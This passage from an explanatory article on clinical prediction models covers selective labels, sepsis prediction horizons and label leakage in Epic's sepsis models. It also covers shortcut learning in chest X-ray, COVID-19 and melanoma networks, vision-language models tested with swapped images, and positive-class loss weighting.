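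Without this requirement, the model learned that risk rises and then falls with age. Routine screening in the UK starts at 50, so the youngest women who had mammograms were unusually likely to have cancer. With the requirement, the model learned a more plausible trend. Among women without a mammogram who attended a later follow-up visit, cancer was more common in the fifth with the highest predicted risk (4.1%) than in the fifth with the lowest (1.6%). Such a model still depends on assumptions about why people get tested, and national statistics count only diagnosed cancers.

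*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) replaces the automatic label of 0 (no disease) for untested patients with an estimated probability of disease. The method trains a model on tested patients, uses it to estimate labels for the others, and alternates between updating the model and the estimates. But if the first model has learned that a normal-looking ECG is a sign of danger, its estimates could repeat that error for untested patients.

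If a test is cheap and safe, a hospital could check a model trained in any of these ways by offering the test to a random sample of patients who would not otherwise have had it. If the disease is common, a few hundred results could reveal that the model ranks lower-risk patients above higher-risk ones, but a rare disease would need a much larger sample. Catheterising people at random would be hard to justify, so a hospital checking a heart model has to use later events or differences in testing between shifts.

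Sometimes the missing outcome can never be observed. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, nobody will learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements of what would have happened to these patients. Researchers can partly check a model's predictions for these patients against such judgements, but the experts may share the beliefs that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

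## Setting the moment at which the model must predict

A model that reads X-rays makes one prediction per image, but an early-warning model makes a new prediction every few minutes throughout a patient's hospital stay. Its developers must therefore also decide which predictions come early enough to count. This decision is especially important for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs are vague.

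Much of the evidence concerns a model from Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software. The first version, released in 2018, scores each inpatient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic released a second version in 2022.

### Which patients have sepsis, and when it began

No single test confirms sepsis, so developers find cases by applying a rule to the records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three common rules to the same 198,494 hospital visits and tested the second Epic model against each.

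| Definition and main use | What the record must show | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (research) | A culture, antibiotics and a rise in an organ-failure score | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reports) | Signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 4.5 hours |
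| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | A culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 1.4 hours |

A hospital that switched from SEP-1 to Sepsis-3 would report about two and a half times as much sepsis, even if its patients stayed the same. The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels but ranked patients most accurately when SEP-1 defined sepsis, perhaps because SEP-1 relies more on vital signs and blood tests, which the model receives as inputs, and less on doctors' decisions.

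Even studies that use the same definition can disagree about when sepsis began. For example, a patient's heart rate and breathing might speed up at 10:00. A doctor orders a blood culture at 11:00, the patient receives antibiotics at 12:00, and at 14:00 a blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, which raises her organ-failure score. Dutta and colleagues date Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first, so her sepsis began at 11:00. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, by Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, also uses Sepsis-3 but dates it from the rise in the organ-failure score, at 14:00. An alert at 13:00, an hour after the antibiotics, is two hours late by the first rule but an hour early by the second.

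Billing codes, another source of labels, apply to a whole hospital stay, so developers need some other way to date the onset. When Andrew Wong and other University of Michigan researchers tested the first Epic model in 2021, one of them complained that Epic's definition relied on billing codes alone and was "imprecise", according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Using a definition based on SEP-1, the Michigan team measured an AUROC of 0.63. Dutta and colleagues recount that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

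Labels based on Sepsis-3 or the surveillance definition are also selective, because they depend on a doctor ordering a culture and antibiotics.

### How far ahead to predict

The prediction horizon is the period within which the event must happen for a prediction to count as correct. If sepsis begins at time *T* and the horizon is *h* hours, the label for a prediction made at time *t* is

y(t) = 1 if t < T ≤ t + h, and 0 otherwise

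The imagined patient's onset is at 14:00. With a six-hour horizon, each hourly prediction from 8:00 to 13:00 has the label 1. With a two-hour horizon, only the predictions at 12:00 and 13:00 have that label, and by then her doctor has already acted.

Predictions over longer horizons give staff more time to act but less information about when to act. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second Epic model at four US health systems. With a four-hour horizon, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find a correct one. The range fell to 21 to 35 with a 12-hour horizon, and to 4 to 8 when sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. Wong and colleagues suggest that predictions over a whole stay could help staff choose patients for a watch list. Such predictions are less useful for deciding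 whether to start antibiotics now.

Developers sometimes delay alerts on purpose. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital where the sepsis system TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction, at clinicians' request. According to Do and colleagues, the scoring rule in a 2019 public contest similarly rewarded early detection but penalised very early alarms.

### Inputs that record a doctor's suspicion

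Label leakage occurs when inputs reveal the label because staff recorded them after someone had suspected or treated the disease. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order a blood culture for 35 of the 50 before the patients meet the formal criteria, and for 95 of the other 950. A model whose only input is whether a doctor ordered a culture would give patients with an order a risk of 27% (35 of 130) and everyone else 1.7% (15 of 870).

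For a yes-or-no input, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here, with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it is 0.80, which looks respectable even though the model only repeats the doctor's decision to order a culture. Before doctors order any cultures, every patient has the same score and the AUROC is 0.5.

Training encourages this because any input that predicts the label lowers the loss, whether or not the doctor already knows what it indicates. Removing orders from the inputs helps but may not be enough, because the presence or absence of a lactate result still shows whether somebody wanted the test. Do and colleagues gave their models a marker for each missing measurement but caution that such markers may encode local habits.

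### The first Epic model before treatment

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the first Epic model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act. The model's inputs included antibiotics. The study covered 77,582 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis, defined by either the surveillance criteria or SEP-1, occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%).

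The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For each admission, the researchers took the model's highest score before a given cut-off time and counted a score of six or more as an alert.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
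|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model flagged about 2,980 of the sepsis patients at some point, but only about 750 before a doctor had ordered anything. The AUROC was 0.53 when predictions were cut off at the first blood culture order and 0.61 when they were cut off at the first fluids order. Doctors may order cultures when they already strongly suspect sepsis.

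Another possible explanation for the fall is that records contain less information early in a stay, so any model would do worse then. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

First, they split the sepsis patients into fifths by the number of orders on file when treatment began. In every fifth, the model did worse before treatment than before patients met the sepsis criteria, so a shortage of data can't account for the whole drop in performance. But the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew, which suggests that the shortage accounts for some of the drop.

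Second, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before the criteria were met to 0.51 for predictions made before treatment, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the Epic model would have lost the same 0.09 without relying on doctors' actions, then that reliance explains the remaining 0.06 of its fall. This estimate is rough because the two models differed in other ways, but it fits the researchers' conclusion that leakage and sparse data both contributed.

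### Scoring each patient or each prediction

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance, which may be partly because the scoring method takes each patient's highest score. In the Michigan data, the median sepsis patient met the criteria after 5 hours, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours, so the patients without sepsis had many more chances to score highly. A model that raised alerts at random, with a 2% chance each hour for every patient, would flag 10% of patients over 5 hours and 82% over 86 hours. Real scores vary less from hour to hour, so the effect is smaller.

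The sensitivities and PPVs imply that roughly 15,000 patients without sepsis triggered an alert in each of the three analyses, so the earlier cut-offs seem to have shortened only the sepsis patients' records. This can lower the AUROC. Do and colleagues applied one model to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin and scored each patient by their highest prediction. When they gave patients without sepsis an artificial end point, matched to the time when a sepsis patient fell ill, the AUROC rose by 0.08. A similar adjustment might well lift the Epic model's 0.47 above chance, although it would probably lift the simple model's 0.51 too.

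Scoring by patient can also make a model look better than it is. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second Epic model on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. This method ignores false alerts that sepsis patients triggered more than eight hours before onset. The results also looked better because half of the patients without sepsis stayed less than five hours, which left little time for false alerts.

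The researchers then checked, for each hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later, correct ones.

Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions with an eight-hour horizon, but their AUROC was 0.84. Their hospitals had trained the model on local data, whereas Tuttle and colleagues used the general version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, so giving higher scores early in a stay, when most sepsis begins, did not in itself raise the model's AUROC.

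### Evaluations of the second version

Kamran and colleagues' result applies to the first version of Epic's model, which the company said more than 100 health care organisations were still using in August 2025. By then, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the second version. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. When the researchers moved the cut-off time for predictions to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the second version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

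This is good evidence that the new model depends much less on doctors' suspicions, but it probably overstates how many patients the model would help. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the developer considers scores unreliable at that point. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Among the remaining patients, at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of those flagged had sepsis. The alerts were also live during the study, so they could have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that define Sepsis-3.

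Dutta and colleagues, whose hospitals ran the model silently, report no significant loss of accuracy when they count only predictions made before treatment. This result is almost guaranteed for two of their three sepsis definitions, Sepsis-3 and the surveillance definition. Both usually place onset at the first culture or antibiotic order, so discarding predictions made after those orders removes very little. The third definition, SEP-1, dates onset without using orders, and under it the AUROC fell slightly. A lactate test is not part of the Sepsis-3 definition, and when they cut off predictions at the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision rose at the same time, so the mix of patients may also have changed.

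### Evidence that alerts help patients

A model with mediocre accuracy might still help if its alerts make doctors act faster. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomised study of the first Epic model in one Cleveland emergency department in 2019. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that clinicians saw the alerts for 285 patients, while the system silenced them for another 313. The first group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the second, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). Randomisation makes this the strongest evidence for the model. Its main weakness is that 598 patients in one department are too few to measure an effect on deaths. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the same model that found no improvement in the time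 to antibiotics.

The Cleveland and Michigan results are compatible. A doctor may order a lactate test at 11:00 but not start antibiotics until 14:00. An alert at noon would give that doctor little new information, but it could still lead to earlier treatment.

The TREWS study followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Physician's Weekly reports that the analysis covered 6,877 sepsis patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, so the alerts came in time to affect treatment. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Among patients also flagged as high-risk, the reduction was 4.5 points, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Medical Xpress also reports that several of the researchers had financial ties to the company Bayesian Health.

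However, every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study compares patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly with those whose alerts were confirmed late or never. These groups may differ for reasons unrelated to TREWS. For example, clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards or to patients with typical symptoms that are easier to treat. Adjustment can remove such differences only if the records capture them.

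A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, compared two groups of encounters at one health system: 86,884 from before clinicians were shown the Epic scores and 14,254 from the four months afterwards. Models trained on the earlier group estimated what would have happened without the scores. Mortality was 1.21%, against an expected 1.82%, and 43.5% of patients received antibiotics, against an expected 47.0%. The lower antibiotic use is encouraging because many worry that sepsis alerts lead to unnecessary treatment.

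The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group from the same months, so its estimate of the model's effect includes the effects of any other changes at the hospitals. The size of the estimate suggests there were other changes. Mortality was a third lower than expected, and sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all deaths involving sepsis. The study also included about 195 encounters a day in the first period and 111 in the second, so the two groups of patients may not have been alike. The second period ended on 26 December and so missed most of the winter.

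### Scoring only the predictions that could change care

Developers can check whether a model's warnings come in time before any trial begins:

1. **Choose the cut-off.** Name the action that the alert should prompt and find when doctors ordered it for each patient. If the alert is meant to speed up antibiotics, the cut-off is the first antibiotic order, minus the time staff need to respond to an alert.
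2. **Add a stricter cut-off.** Repeat the analysis with the first order for a culture, lactate test, fluids or antibiotics. The difference between the two results shows how much the model's accuracy depends on doctors who already suspect sepsis.
3. **Treat both groups alike.** Discard all predictions after the cut-off, and give patients without sepsis end points drawn from the sepsis patients' cut-off times.
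4. **Keep the patients the model had no chance to catch.** Count a sepsis patient with no usable score before the cut-off as missed. At Wong and colleagues' Michigan site, this would reduce the model's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.
5. **Simulate the alerts.** Apply the hospital's own threshold and muting rule, then report the share of sepsis patients caught in time and the number of false alerts per day.
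6. **Compare with a model that receives no orders.** If a few vital signs do as well before the cut-off, the more complicated model is adding little that doctors don't know.

An order is only a proxy for suspicion, because a doctor may suspect sepsis for hours before ordering a test. The team should therefore also read the notes of a sample of patients the model flagged before the cut-off, to see how many the doctors were already worried about.

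## Assembling training data and checking for shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. An image model can lower its loss by using traces of where and how staff took the image, just as a sepsis model can by using doctors' orders.

Shortcuts often come from the way a team collects its cases. Suppose a team gathers X-rays from 1,000 people with pneumonia and 1,000 without. Hospital A supplies 800 of the pneumonia X-rays and 200 of the others, hospital B supplies the rest, and each hospital's scanner prints its own mark in the corner. A model that uses only the mark and labels every X-ray from hospital A as pneumonia is right for 1,600 of the 2,000 people, or 80%. Within either hospital, it gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5.

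Suppose the model can also see a real sign in the lungs, which appears in 70% of people with pneumonia and 30% of people without it at both hospitals. The scores with the lowest loss combine the sign and the mark:

| | Sign in the lungs | No sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90% | 63% |
| Hospital B | 37% | 10% |

This model has learned something about pneumonia, but it still ranks a hospital A patient without the sign above a hospital B patient who has it.

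### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found this pattern in real data. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels, taken from radiology reports, marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The difference arose partly because most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, and partly because Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia that a radiologist mentioned only as a possibility.

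A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals. But its AUROC was only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients, about the same as for networks trained on each hospital's images separately. Much of the 0.931 came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

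The researchers then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the proportion of those cases that came from each site varied between sets.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new patients from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
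| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network seemed to do, but its performance on the Indiana data did not improve. The imbalance may have made the network worse there. This is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and each of its figures could be off by almost 0.1.

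Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to show left and right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify it.

Training on data from a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. A network correctly distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department X-rays from its ward X-rays in all 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments turned out to use scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

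### COVID-19, skin markings and chest drains

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so the source predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, taking 408 positive images from a collection of published figures and web pages and the negatives from ChestX-ray14. The models did well on new images from those sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

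The researchers then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Because this swap used only one pair of images, it doesn't show how often markers affect the score this much.

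Skin markings had a similar effect on a melanoma network approved for sale in Europe. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without purple surgical ink beside them. The network misclassified 17 of the benign moles as melanomas without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the photographs, the network misclassified three benign moles and still detected every melanoma. They suggest that melanomas in the training data had been marked with ink more often than benign moles.

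Chest drains can also act as a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner's audit had found them in most of ChestX-ray14's images of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax). In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on a network trained on this dataset. Its AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The weakness was hard to see in the overall figure of 0.87 because most of the test cases had drains. Patients without a drain most need an alert, since nobody has treated them yet.

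*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains even when the label was negative. Cases without a drain might be harder to detect, perhaps because doctors don't drain small collapses, but the size of the collapse can't easily explain the higher scores on negative images.

### Race, age and sex

Networks can also use features that people can't see. In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do. The journal version appeared in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author. On chest X-rays, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was 0.97 to 0.99, and at least 0.96 at hospitals that had supplied no training images. Body mass index alone gave 0.55 and disease labels at most 0.61, so neither explained the result. The networks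 still did well on images that the researchers had filtered until radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

The researchers also took a network trained only to detect disease, froze its parameters and trained a new final layer to predict race from the network's activations. The AUROC for Black patients was 0.86. The activations therefore contained information about race, although this doesn't prove that the network used it to detect disease.

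In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that models use demographic information as a shortcut. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, varying the target, the demographic attribute and the training method. Models whose internal representations contained more information about age, race or sex tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. Standard models missed cases of enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. If the condition is more common in old age, a model that infers age will give young patients lower scores, so more young patients who have the condition will fall below the threshold and be missed.

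Methods designed to remove such shortcuts closed the gaps in the Boston data with little loss of AUROC, but did not reliably close them elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared 16 combinations of target and attribute. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on outside data. In another three, fairness in Boston was a poor predictor of fairness elsewhere. Models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new sites. For the target "no finding", however, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration.

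### Vision-language models without the image

A vision-language model that answers questions about an image can also learn shortcuts from the wording of the question. If the answer to most training questions about a finding is "yes", the model can lower its loss without using the image.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. For questions about whether a finding was present, they kept the wording but swapped in another patient's X-ray. The new X-ray had the same correct answer in one test and the opposite answer in the other. A system that used the image perfectly would change none of its correct answers in the first test and all of them in the second.

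| System | Accuracy, all questions | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

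LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. The text-only model beat both without being given any X-rays. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, but this is weak evidence of medical ability because answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored 50% to 73%.

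Removing the image is a weaker test than swapping it, because the result depends on how a system responds to a missing image. Without an image, Gemma refused to answer any question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers. Neither result shows whether the system used the right part of the X-ray when the image was included.

Other tests have found similar weaknesses. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical questions that required them. Among four leading commercial models, the largest drop in accuracy was 27.9 percentage points and the smallest was only 2.4. Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, found that models did better than chance on specialist exams when given only the answer choices. *SurgCheck* (2026) kept the surgical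 images but removed hints from the questions, for example by replacing an instrument's name with "tool". Performance dropped sharply on questions about what the surgeon was doing and to which tissue.

The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those in these studies and may rely less on the text. A high score on medical image questions is still weak evidence that a model can read images unless someone has also tested it with the wrong image.

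### Patients who are missing from the data

A model can also fail because its training data contain too few patients of some kind. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of cervical fractures, which affect the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of all the fractures but about seven in twelve of those the network missed.

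*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that its melanomas were mainly from people with fair skin and mostly not on the face, palms or soles. A network trained on those images has little chance to learn what melanoma looks like on dark skin or on the soles. Its overall accuracy on similar images would not reveal this gap.

Using healthy controls can also make a model look more accurate than it would be in practice. Suppose a pneumonia model flags 95% of severe cases, 50% of mild ones, 2% of healthy volunteers and 20% of people with other heart or lung diseases. A team that tests it on severe cases and healthy volunteers will report a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. In an emergency department where half of the pneumonia cases are mild and 40% of the patients without pneumonia have another heart or lung disease, its sensitivity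 is 72.5% and its specificity is 90.8%.

Training on such extremes causes a further problem. If every negative image shows a healthy chest, any abnormality predicts the label, and the model can reach a low loss by learning to recognise illness in general, without learning how pneumonia differs from heart failure. The training data therefore need to include patients whom doctors suspected of having pneumonia but who turned out to have something else.

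### Checks and what they can miss

The easiest check is to calculate the AUROC separately for each hospital. This would expose the hypothetical model that reads the scanner's mark. At Mount Sinai, the team would also have had to calculate it separately for each of the two departments. But splitting the results by location would not reveal a model that relies on chest drains.

Testing a model at a new hospital exposes shortcuts that work only at the old one. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity at outside hospitals. But hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that detects drains instead of collapsed lungs could still do well at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray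 beam at unfamiliar hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, using it as a shortcut will raise the model's score at the new one too. A drop in accuracy can have causes other than shortcuts, such as a different mix of patients or a different way of labelling them.

A team can also match each patient who has the disease with a control of the same age and sex from the same scanner, though matching works only for features that someone recorded. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a related method to compare demographic groups, giving each group the same mix of findings and labels so that differences between patients don't look like unfairness in the model.

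Editing an image gives the most direct evidence that a model uses a feature, because everything else stays the same, but someone must think of the feature first. Masking everything outside the lungs is less general than it seems, because it leaves the sharpness and contrast of the lungs, which can also identify a scanner. The race experiments show that such information can be spread widely across an image. The AUROC for identifying White patients stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever ninth of the X-ray the researchers blacked out.

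Predicting the hospital from a model's internal numbers, as Banerjee and colleagues did with race, shows whether the model has that information but not whether it affects the score. The same idea can be used to test a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that respond only to an image's sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains a shortcut. The method found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular COVID-19 dataset, and neither in three datasets assembled by medical professionals, though it can't rule out other kinds of shortcuts.

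Saliency maps colour the parts of an image that most affected the score. They helped DeGrave and colleagues notice the left-right markers, which the team then tested by editing the images. But a map shows only which region affected the score, not which feature within it, so a highlighted lung could mean pneumonia or the texture of a particular scanner's images. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, the maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, yet the results still showed bias from the databases.

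Reviewing a model's mistakes can reveal unexpected shortcuts. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the drain problem this way, when a radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. They also used a computer to group similar images. Drains appeared in 17% of the group with the most errors and 84% of the group with the fewest. The same method found nothing useful in a set of limb X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason such grouping can fail. The grouping uses the network's internal numbers, and training may have removed the subtle differences between images that cause the errors.

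### Remedies

The most dependable remedy is to collect data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. When Zech and colleagues trained a network with equal pneumonia rates at its two training sites, it did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test set. It had the lowest internal AUROC of the five networks, so a developer who compared only internal AUROCs would have rejected it.

If the data already exist, reweighting can have a similar effect. In the invented example, the team could give each of the 200 negatives from hospital A and the 200 positives from hospital B a weight of 2.5, and everyone else a weight of 0.625. Each combination of hospital and label then counts as 500 people, and the mark no longer predicts pneumonia. The best score becomes 70% for anyone with the sign in their lungs and 30% for anyone without it, at either hospital. However, those 400 people carry half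 of the total weight, so chance differences among them matter more. The scores will also need recalibrating to the true rate of pneumonia at each hospital.

Adversarial removal adds a second network, trained to predict the hospital or some other attribute from the first network's internal numbers. Training rewards the first network for predicting the disease and for making the second network fail. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) used this method to hide the direction of the X-ray beam, which often differs between bedridden patients and those who can stand. The resulting model did better than a standard model on X-rays from an outside hospital.

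Neither reweighting nor adversarial removal can fix a dataset like the early COVID-19 collections. If every positive comes from one source and every negative from another, there are no negatives from the first source to weight more heavily, and removing information about the source from a network's features also removes information about the disease. Both methods also need the shortcut feature, such as the source, to be recorded for each training image.

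Adding more hospitals helps if it weakens the link between hospital and disease. The systematic review found that training on data from several centres improved results at other centres, while *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cautions that more data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. Zech and colleagues' results are consistent with both. Their network trained on two hospitals had a higher AUROC in Indiana (0.815) than those trained on one (0.725 and 0.756), although with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Its AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set was still far too optimistic as an estimate of its performance in Indiana.

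*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes training vision-language models on pairs of similar images with different correct answers, and penalising them for giving the same answer to both. This is meant to stop the models from relying on cues in the question, but they could still tell the two images apart by a drain or a scanner's mark.

A team building a pneumothorax detector for emergency departments could keep it from relying on chest drains by training and testing it only on X-rays taken before treatment. This would leave fewer positive images, but they would come from untreated patients, whom the detector is meant to identify. Adding X-rays from more hospitals wouldn't solve the problem, because hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains.

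## Choosing the loss, the list of findings and the pretraining

Two models trained on the same X-rays with the same labels can produce very different risk estimates for the same patient. The loss determines which mistakes are penalized most during training, the list of findings determines which diseases the model is trained to detect, and pretraining determines what the model has learned before it is trained on the labels.

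### Weighting the rare cases

If 1% of patients have a disease, 99% of the terms in the average cross-entropy come from people without it. Developers often worry that the model will neglect the sick, so they multiply the loss for each positive case by a weight *w*:

loss = −w y ln(v) − (1 − y) ln(1 − v)

In a group of patients with the same inputs, of whom a share *p* carry the label 1, the lowest average loss now comes where

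v/(1 − v) = w × p/(1 − p)

The weight therefore multiplies the predicted odds by *w*. Setting *w* = 99 makes the 1% and the 99% count equally. A patient with a true risk of 1% then has true odds of 1/99 but predicted odds of 1, which is a predicted risk of 50%.

Weighting the loss doesn't change how a flexible model ranks patients, so it doesn't improve AUROC. Changing the unweighted model's threshold would give the same gain in sensitivity. An alert threshold of 50% on the weighted model flags the same patients as a threshold of 1% on the unweighted one.

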